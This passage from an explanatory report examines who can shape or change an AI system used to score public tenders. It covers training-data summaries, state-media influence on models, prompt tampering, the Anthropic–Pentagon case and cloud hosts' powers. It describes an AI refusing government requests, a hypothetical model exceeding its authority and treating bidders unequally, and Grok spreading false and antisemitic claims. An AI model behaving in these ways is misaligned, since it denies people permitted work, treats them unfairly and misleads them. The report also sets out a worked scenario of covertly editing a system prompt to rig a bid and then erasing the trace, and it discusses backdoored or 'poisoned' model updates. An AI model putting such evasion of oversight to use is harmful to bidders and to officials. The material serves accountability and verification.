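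The prospect of fines seems to have prompted some developers to publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) complained in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none as of March 2026. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, three days before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December it had found 80, though it believed another 46 models still needed one (*GPAI Training Transparency*).

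California's AB 2013 reaches further back, covering generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022, according to the bill text in the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024). Developers had to post their documentation by 1 January 2026, with exemptions for systems used in security, aircraft operation and national defence, as AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* summarises. The documentation must include the sources and owners of the data, the number of data points and the period of collection, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025).

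Developers have disclosed little under California's AB 2013. The law requires a "high-level summary" but does not define how detailed it must be, as PYMNTS noted, and it sets no penalty of its own, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted documents, but neither named a specific dataset, according to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (Goodwin, 2026). xAI sued to have the law struck down.

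### Two summaries, read by a procurement officer

Suppose the town's procurement officer has to choose between two base models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the Swiss National AI Institute's open model, Apertus 1.5. The officer opens OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which both follow the EU template.

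| The officer's question | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How much text? | More than 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) | 17 trillion tokens |
| Which public datasets? | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; OpenAI describes the others only by type | The large ones by name, with links, and a full list online |
| Which websites did the developer crawl? | Types of site, such as "legal and government resources" | The institute ticks "yes" and gives no details |
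| Any private datasets from third parties? | Yes, from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | No |
| Any users' conversations? | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | No |
| Any synthetic data? | Yes, from GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and from unnamed models | Yes, without details |

With Apertus, the officer could ask a technician to download the named datasets and search them for Firm B. The technician could count how many pages mention the firm, see who published them and check what the filters removed. The officer would learn more about the training data than with most models, but some gaps would remain, because the institute does not describe its synthetic data and had not yet published the code that prepares the text for version 1.5.

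OpenAI's summary allows no such search. The officer would learn that the newest data dates from August 2026 and that experienced professionals created examples of "real-world knowledge work" for OpenAI and its vendors. Those examples could well include judging bids, and what the professionals considered a good bid would matter a good deal to the town, but the summary gives no further detail. An officer in Tirana would also read that the data has "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages, which do not include Albanian, but would find no figure for any language.

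The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. It gave Apertus 1.5 a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+. It gave a B+ and a C+ to a summary from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which provides its own language model, PLLuM. A ministry that provides its own model can inspect the training data directly and is solely responsible for what is in it.

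Neither summary would help explain the six extra points for Firm B, because the developer writes each one before the town's contractor adds any examples.

Developers have not clearly become more open. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers on what they disclose. Their average score for data was 20%, and four got zero. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported an average score across all topics of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from a harder test and a different group of companies, since this edition added indicators, some of them on how developers acquire their data, and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The scores also predate the EU summaries of 2026, which should raise some of them.

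### Does political control of the sources reach the model?

Waight, Yang and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far of whether people who control a body of text can influence models trained on it. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), reports six linked studies, mostly about China. They first collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, then searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public training dataset of web pages, for long passages that also appeared in those articles.

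About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, because other sites had copied the text. A developer who only blocked official websites would miss most of the matching documents.

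To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers took Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper because the researchers controlled the added training data.

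They could not do this with commercial models, so they compared languages instead. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language had been used for each. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with about 50% for other questions. In a further study of 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their own borders, models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free.

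In the Llama experiment, scripted articles had a larger effect than other Chinese text. This partly answers the objection that people writing in Chinese may simply be more positive about China, whatever the state does. The 37-country result is only a correlation. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations and that nobody can observe a commercial model trained without state media.

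The models in the paper are also old, but Messing, one of the co-authors, repeated several of the studies on current models. Across 38 countries, he found a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and how much more favourable the local-language answers were. This is a very strong correlation, though it comes from the same team using the same method.

State media may matter more in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Kazakhstan is one of the 37 countries in the *Nature* paper, and SKAI's base model, Alem LLM, works in Kazakh. But the researchers tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their result is a reason to test Alem LLM but does not show how it would perform.

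The US government has tested Chinese models more directly. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. On one set of questions, the DeepSeek model V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

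CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these scores cannot be compared with those in the DeepSeek report.

CAISI is not a neutral judge, since it belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Its test counts only Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it cannot detect an American slant. The results also don't show where DeepSeek's slant came from. The model could have absorbed it from Chinese web pages, or the company could have trained it in deliberately to satisfy Chinese regulators. A government choosing a base model may not care which happened,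 but it would need to know if it hoped to remove the slant.

None of these studies involved marking bids, and a model that produces favourable text about a ruling party will not necessarily give higher marks to a particular road builder. The risk seems greatest where a state-owned firm competes with private ones, because much of the text about that firm would come from state-controlled media.

### Why it is hard to work out afterwards

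Suppose Firm A suspects that the model marked it down because of an old newspaper article. The sure way to find out would be to train the model again without the article and compare the marks. For a large base model, this would mean repeating a very expensive training run to test one document.

Researchers can instead estimate the effect with influence functions, which use the weights to calculate how the output would shift if one training example counted slightly less. They require both the weights and the training data, and for large models the result is only approximate. They also work poorly when many texts repeat the same thing. If fifty newspapers ran the story about Firm A, removing any one article would barely change the output, even if together the articles caused the firm to lose the contract.

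Firm A might ask only whether the developer used the article in training. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on, so an investigator can check whether it assigns the article an unusually high probability. But a tender notice full of standard phrases will get a high probability even if the model was never trained on it, and an article that appeared once among trillions of words may have no measurable effect.

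Waight and colleagues used a stricter version of this test. They gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These completions are good evidence that such text was in the training data, since a model is unlikely to guess ten distinctive words. Failure to complete a phrase is much weaker evidence that the text was absent, because the models also failed on most phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. A completion also doesn't show which source the text came from, because other sites widely copy official text.

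Developers can make the test harder without meaning to hide anything. To stop Apertus from reciting copyrighted text, the Swiss National AI Institute skipped about one token in fifty when training the model to predict the next token. An investigator who relied on long recited passages could miss documents that the institute openly lists.

### Proving the training data from the start

A verifier can check much more if the developer keeps the right records during training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. The paper contributes two methods. In one, the developer commits to a random seed before training. The other tests for the model's temporary overfitting to recent training examples. A check based on these methods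 could work as follows for a contractor fine-tuning the town's model.

1. Before training, the contractor gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of the training files and of the random seed, the number that fixes every chance choice in training. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The contractor then can't try out different seeds later until a false account fits the finished model.
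2. During training, the contractor regularly saves a copy of the weights and logs which examples it used between one copy and the next.
3. Afterwards, the verifier picks a few of these intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved weights and checks that the result closely matches the next copy.
4. The verifier also tests each copy on the examples it had just learned from. For a short time, a model predicts these better than similar text it has not seen. Examples that the contractor listed but never used won't show this effect, while a hidden example that the verifier already suspects may show it.

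In experiments, Choi and colleagues caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every known attack on earlier proposals for proving that a training run took place. They designed their methods to fit how most developers already train large models.

The storage and computation required look manageable. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so 100 saved copies need 14 terabytes, plus the extra data needed to resume training exactly. Repeating three of the 100 intervals would add about 3% to the computation. Fine-tuning on a thousand tenders takes so much less computation that the town could probably afford to repeat the whole run.

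Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for base models. The verifier has to see the training data and the weights, which most developers guard closely, so both sides would need to agree on a verifier they trust. Different processors also round numbers slightly differently, so a repeated training run may not match the original exactly and the verifier has to accept small differences. A cheating developer might be able to hide a few examples within that margin. And a developer that made no commitment beforehand can't make one once the model is finished.

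Even a perfect proof would show only which files the contractor used. In the road tender, it would confirm that the model learned from nothing but the town's thousand past tenders, whose scores included the six extra points for Firm B. The town would still have to pay the outside engineers to re-mark the old proposals.

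## Who can change the system's behaviour after it is delivered?

Once outside engineers have re-marked the old proposals, the town can have its model retrained on the corrected marks, test it and accept it. The test results apply only to the system as it was that day. Several people can still change its behaviour afterwards, most of them without changing the model's weights.

### Six places to make a change

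A new model version replaces all the weights. Some suppliers offer both a dated version that stays the same and a general name that always points to the newest version, so a town that uses the general name can get a different model without doing anything. Editing the system prompt takes almost no time or money, whereas further fine-tuning takes both, as well as a set of examples.

Safety filters are separate programs that block some requests and answers. A filter meant to stop bomb-making advice might remove the page on rock blasting from a road builder's proposal. The documents the system retrieves change whenever somebody edits the document store or, if the system searches the web, whenever anyone publishes a page.

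Score weightings are numbers in the ordinary software that adds up the marks, here 50 points for price and 50 for the proposal. They are separate from the model's weights. A threshold is a cut-off, such as the minimum mark a proposal needs to stay in the contest. If the town set the minimum at 27, Firm A would be eliminated, because its proposal got 26.

| What can change | Who has access | Trace a change leaves | Who would notice |
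|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer releases it; the town or host switches to it | A new version name, unless the town uses a general one | Staff who run old proposals through it again |
| Fine-tuning | The contractor, or anyone else with the weights and training software | A weights file with a new fingerprint, and training logs | Testers who compare marks before and after |
| System prompt, and the code that assembles it | The town's administrators, the contractor and sometimes the developer | A dated entry, if the town keeps a version history | Whoever reads that history |
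| Safety filters | The developer or host, and sometimes the town | A changed setting and a log of blocked text | Officials, if the system refuses a request; perhaps nobody, if it silently drops text |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever maintains the store, or anyone who can publish a web page | An edit date, or a saved copy of what the model received | A firm that can see its own file |
| Weightings and thresholds | The town's administrators or the contractor | A changed number in the code or settings | Any bidder who can recompute the scores |

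The last row is the safest, provided the town publishes its rules and the marks. Changing the split to 30 points for price and 70 for the proposal would favour firms with good proposals and high prices, but Firm A could detect the change by recalculating the scores.

### One changed line in the road tender

The town's approved system prompt contains the sentence "Reserve 20 of the 50 points for experience with similar roads." With this prompt, the model gives Firm B 12 points for experience and 17 for the rest of its proposal. Adding Firm B's 45 points for price to those 29 gives 74, so Firm A wins with 76.

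Just before the official runs the evaluation, one of the contractor's employees adds "and count a depot in the town as such experience" to the end of the sentence. Only B has a depot there, so its experience mark rises from 12 to 17 and its total to 79, while A's and C's marks stay the same. B wins, and the employee deletes the added words after the run.

The official receives a ranking, the marks and a paragraph of generated reasons, which might praise B's "strong local experience". The price points are correct, the weightings match the published rules, the model version is the one the town tested, and anyone who tests the system a week later will find nothing wrong with it.

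If the software saves the complete prompt with every output, an investigator can compare the saved copy with the approved text and find the ten extra words. If it doesn't, the town can run the three proposals through the approved prompt again, perhaps twenty times to allow for randomness. If B's mark then stays within a point or two of 29, the original 34 needs an explanation. Rerunning the proposals only works if the town can still use the same version of the model.

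The employee may have made the edit because they thought a nearby firm would fix potholes faster, not because they took a bribe. Firm A would still have lost because of a criterion that the tender documents never mentioned.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Something similar happened in public to Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version that replies to posts. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement quoted by IT-Online. For several hours, Grok inserted false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that users spotted the false claims.

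xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. It did not name the person responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. Grok's own replies described an instruction to treat the "white genocide" story as real and to work it into every answer. But chatbots can make such things up, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* cautioned.

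xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to stop employees from editing them without review. It also promised a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In February, the company had already blamed another unauthorised change after Grok briefly censored some sources.

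Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler shortly after two updates. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed the published prompt over the weekend of 4 July to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code restored a set of old instructions. That update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

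The old instructions included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post", according to Dataconomy. They would encourage a chatbot to answer an extremist in the same tone. eWeek reported that Grok also insulted Turkey's president and that a Turkish court restricted access to its content. This time xAI blamed the code update rather than a rogue employee. It removed the old instructions, rebuilt the system and published the new prompt.

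The public record doesn't show how much each change contributed. Anyone could have read the "politically incorrect" line on GitHub, but they probably would not have found the old instructions there, because a different piece of code added them. A published prompt is a useful safeguard only if it is the complete text that the software sends to the model.

Musk also blamed the model itself. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem by editing the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. If he was right, editing the prompt would not have been enough.

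A few days later xAI reported a retrieval problem in the newer Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI said it had adjusted the prompts and shared the details on GitHub (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the surname case, other people's posts had changed Grok's answer without anyone at xAI editing anything.

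People caught these faults quickly because Grok's posts were grotesque and anyone on X could read them. A faulty mark in a road tender would be harder to catch, because only a few officials and bidders will see it and a score like 34 out of 50 looks normal.

### What the Pentagon feared from Anthropic

In 2026 the US government argued in court that Anthropic, a supplier, might change a military AI model on purpose. The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work, since March 2025.

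The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the two sides' terms. Anthropic's usage policy for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human. In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

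Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. That day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designations followed in early March under two different laws.

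Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He added that the model might contain hidden biases or "backdoors", which the court understood as ways for Anthropic to access the model after deployment.

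Anthropic replied that it had no technical means of interfering once it had handed the model to the department or a main contractor. It could not access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what users asked. The weights of a deployed model do not change on their own. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new version, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce the two prohibitions, which existed only in the contract.

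This evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector, so it was not neutral. But the government did not rebut it, and relied on the same statement to describe how the department tests new models.

The government then narrowed its claim. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government argued in later filings that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and that live access was not the department's "true concern".

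The narrower claim is harder to dismiss, because a customer who wants the next version has to accept whatever weights the developer has trained, and even careful testers can try only a fraction of the situations in which a model will be used. But this is true of every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic in particular.

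Anthropic's defence also depends on how a customer receives the model. Its commercial version has safeguards that can intervene while someone is using it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using this version and found that it refused some requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The customer wanted this change, but it shows that a model's behaviour can change after delivery. A public body that rents a commercial model over the internet, as AKSHI may well do, cannot assume that its supplier has lost access.

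### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that this definition covers covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The evidence included an email of 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which Michael told the company "we are very close here" on a new contract.

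The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law in that case, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate the technology, as PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explained.

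Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). PJ Media noted that the record included cases of Claude refusing government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents.

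Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her reading, a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose the kind of risk the law addresses, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two courts applied different definitions of a supply-chain risk, so their rulings on that question can both stand. But they reached opposite conclusions on whether the government was retaliating for Anthropic's speech.

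The majority makes a sound practical point that a commander needs to know whether a model will do a lawful task, whatever the reason for a refusal. But its reading of "manipulate" is very broad. Anthropic argues that it could presumptively cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It could at least cover every major AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The department could also have met its need by choosing another supplier, which Lin's ruling leaves it free to do.

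On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The appeals ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

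### What a contract can require

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed officials to put the provision at the centre of the dispute, "any lawful use", into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The provision limits what the supplier can forbid, but it doesn't stop the department from changing a system prompt or require the department to tell anyone about the change.

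Another federal rule, President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directed the White House budget office to let suppliers of language models meet a transparency requirement by disclosing either the system prompt or other documents, such as specifications or test results. The requirement applies only to the supplier, so it doesn't cover lines that an agency adds to the prompt.

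A government that wanted tighter control could write more specific terms. The table shows whom each would bind.

| Term | Supplier | Agency | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Must keep the tested version available and not replace it | May still choose to switch | Can order the agency to switch |
| Notice of changes | Must announce changes to the model and filters | Need not announce its own changes | Not bound |
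| Disclosure of system prompts | Must reveal the instructions it adds | Can keep its own lines secret | Not bound |
| Two-person approval | Needs two people to approve each change by its staff | Bound only if the term covers its staff too | Can put pressure on both approvers if both work for the ministry |
| Any lawful use | Cannot forbid a lawful use | Gains freedom | Limited only by law |

Most of these terms bind the supplier, because the contract is between the supplier and the agency. The agency can enforce or waive the supplier's promises, and bidders are not parties to the contract. A minister who wants a line added to the prompt can usually instruct the agency to add it. Binding the minister would require a law that covers the agency's own changes and someone outside the ministry who can enforce it.

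Two-person approval would have stopped the contractor's employee in the road tender only if the software had refused to run a prompt without two recorded approvals. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but someone bypassed it. The second approver should also work for a different employer, such as the town's auditor, because two employees of the same contractor may well share an interest.

If the town stays on one version of the system, it keeps the behaviour it tested, but it also keeps any faults it missed and gets no improvements. The supplier will eventually want to retire that version, so the town needs a way to test the next one.

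The defence department's procedure for Claude is a good example to follow. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, testers give each new version prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its answers with earlier results and with human ones. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. The town could do this cheaply with the old proposals that outside engineers have already re-marked. If it repeated the tests after every change to the prompt as well as for each new version, it would catch a lasting preference for firms with a depot, but it would still miss a line that someone added to the prompt and removed half an hour later.

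Owning the servers does not determine who can change the software. On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a five-year deal for Maven, battlefield software from the American company Palantir. Its defence minister said the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and that Poland would hold "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* pointed out that this doesn't establish who writes or updates the software.

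### When nobody has changed anything

A system can also depart from everyone's instructions. Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it sometimes exceeds its authority. Even with full access to the weights and prompts, the developer cannot rely on the model to keep to its task.

Neither side in the Anthropic case disputed that language models can respond in ways that conflict with their trainers' aims, or that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He was talking about Claude, but his concern would apply to a model from any other supplier the department chose.

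A system that only marks proposals can do little beyond its task. If the town also let it write to bidders, it might ask Firm B for a missing insurance certificate but reject Firm A for the same omission, even though nothing in the prompt told it to. The version history would show no edit, so the town would find out only if it kept a record of the system's messages.

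## What power does the owner of the data centre have, and can a government check what is running there?

The town's prompt history, the record of the system's messages and the model itself are files on somebody's machines. Few towns own hardware that can run a large language model, so the town will probably rent machines from a host.

The data centre's owner can read the requests and answers, replace the model with another, alter the software around it, and cut off the service. The owner may also have to use one of these powers if a foreign state orders it to.

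| Power | What it could mean in the road tender | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Read requests | An employee tells Firm B what Firm A has bid | Documented: Microsoft has searched a customer's content for its own investigation |
| Substitute a model or alter software | A cheaper or doctored model marks the proposals | Possible: researchers build tests for it, but there seems to be no confirmed case against a government |
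| Cut off service | The town cannot evaluate the bids in time | Documented: Microsoft disabled services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry |
| Obey a foreign state | The host hands over the bids or stops serving the town | Documented for demands for data and for sanctions, but not for an order to change a model |

### Reading and cutting off

Encryption protects the bids on their way to the data centre and while they are stored on disk. But in practice a language model cannot score an encrypted bid, so the machine has to decrypt the text first. On an ordinary server, someone with enough control over the machine can then copy the decrypted text.

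An employee of the host could decide the road tender with read access alone, without tampering with the model or its marks. For example, the employee could see Firm A's bid of 3.6 million euros before the deadline and tell Firm B, which then cuts its own bid from 4.0 million to 3.5 million. B now gets all 50 price points and A gets 48.6. B's proposal earns another 29 points under the approved prompt, so B wins by 79 to 74.6.

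Microsoft once read a customer's content during one of its own investigations. It defended this in a statement, saying that it had strong evidence of a crime and that a legal team separate from the investigators had reviewed the matter first. It promised not to search customers' email in future unless the circumstances would justify a court order. This limit was sensible, but it was company policy and Microsoft could change it.

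The owner of a data centre can cut off services to part of a foreign government without an order from its own government. Microsoft, whose terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review in 2025 after the Guardian published allegations about a unit of the Israel Defense Forces. Microsoft says it examined only its own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and did not read the customer's content (Microsoft, 2025). In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry. He presented this as the company's own decision.

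### What Washington can demand

The US CLOUD Act of March 2018 allows American authorities to demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, even if the companies store it abroad, as the French site ActuIA explained. Keeping data in Paris therefore gives no protection against the law if an American company runs the data centre.

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate committee investigating public procurement questioned two Microsoft France executives listed as witnesses in the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025): legal director Anton Carniaux and public-sector technical director Pierre Lagarde. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the questions concerned data Microsoft receives from UGAP, the central purchasing body for French schools, town halls and other public bodies. The committee asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass such data to the US government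 without France's agreement. Kunert reported his reply in The Register: "I cannot guarantee that, but, again, it has never happened before."

Microsoft says it would challenge an American demand for European data, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*. If it lost, it would hand the data over. The claim that this has never happened may well be true, but customers would find it hard to check because American courts can forbid a company to tell them about a demand.

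Microsoft received 27,412 requests from police and prosecutors around the world between July and December 2025, according to Cybernews' *Zuständig für alle Behördenanfragen bei Microsoft*. It rejected 20% of them and handed over content such as emails or documents in 5%, or roughly 1,370 cases. Cybernews describes the content as coming from private accounts, so the figures give little idea of how often anyone asks for a government's data. Norman Barbosa, a Microsoft lawyer, said the company gives no government direct access to customer data.

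A host also has its own records that mention its government customers. In May 2026 the Dutch magazine Vrij Nederland revealed that a committee of the US House of Representatives had required Microsoft, Google, Meta and others to hand over internal documents. Welingelichte Kringen's *Microsoft speelt namen van Nederlandse ambtenaren en wetenschappers door aan Amerikaanse overheid* reports that Microsoft's included emails, minutes and invitations from two Dutch regulators, with the officials' names left in. The officials work on an EU law for online platforms that the US government regards as censorship.

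These seem to have been Microsoft's own papers, not files it stored for the regulators, so the case is not evidence that the company opened a customer's data. But it shows that a foreign legislature can get sensitive information from a host without using the CLOUD Act. The Dutch government raised the matter with the US ambassador on 17 August, according to 1848.nl's *Reactie op verzoek commissie over gesprekken met Microsoft, Meta en de Amerikaanse* (2026). Six weeks later it reported that Microsoft had not promised the Dutch competition regulator that it would stop, according to Nieuws.nl's *Geen toezegging na gesprek Microsoft over gelekte ambtenarennamen* (2026).

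### The prosecutor's email

Unlike demands for data, sanctions forbid American companies to serve someone at all. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, and his administration applied them to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Quell (2025), in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, reported for the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Her sources, ICC staff, said he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

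Microsoft has given several accounts of what happened. Brad Smith told journalists that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft repeated this in a statement to the Danish media. In the same statement, it added that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official", but did not say who disconnected him.

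In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president in Britain, went further and told MPs that ending the service was "the ICC's decision", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). One MP objected that Khan had no reason to give up his account and had lost it because of the sanction. Milward answered by comparing the court to the British parliament, whose own digital service can switch a member's email on or off.

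Microsoft then apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The Register's summary, carried in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, connects the apology to Milward's claim that the court, not Microsoft, had turned off the email. After the correction, Microsoft again said that it had been in contact with the court and had never suspended services to it.

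The ICC staff's account and Microsoft's denial can both be true. Microsoft could have disabled Khan's account while continuing to serve the court as a customer. Or the court's administrators could have disabled it because Microsoft could no longer lawfully provide it. Either way, Khan lost his email, and a government that relies on an American host should plan for the same happening to one of its officials.

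On 9 October 2026 the US extended the sanctions to the International Criminal Court itself. It also issued licences that exempt some dealings. One licence, which has no end date, lets American companies keep providing cloud services, data storage and business software, including software for procurement, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. The licence does not cover people who are sanctioned individually, such as Khan.

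Peter Harrell, a scholar at Georgetown University, sees the licence as a sign that Washington wants to avoid strengthening the case for European alternatives, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. This seems right, and it is mildly reassuring for American allies. But the US Treasury can revoke such a licence. The court had already replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product.

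David Newman, a lawyer who spoke alongside Barbosa, argued that US law contains no standing "kill switch" for foreign customers. He said the government has mostly used sanctions and export controls against adversaries, and that using them against partners would certainly end up in court. Even if he is right, that is little comfort to a town whose tender closes on Friday. But neither the CLOUD Act nor sanctions give US officials a way to order a host to change the marks a model gives. A secret order of that kind is only a possibility.

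### Remote attestation, step by step

Substitution is the hardest of the four powers to notice, since the service keeps running and the answers look normal. The customer can check for it with remote attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about which software it is running, so the customer does not have to take the host's word for it.

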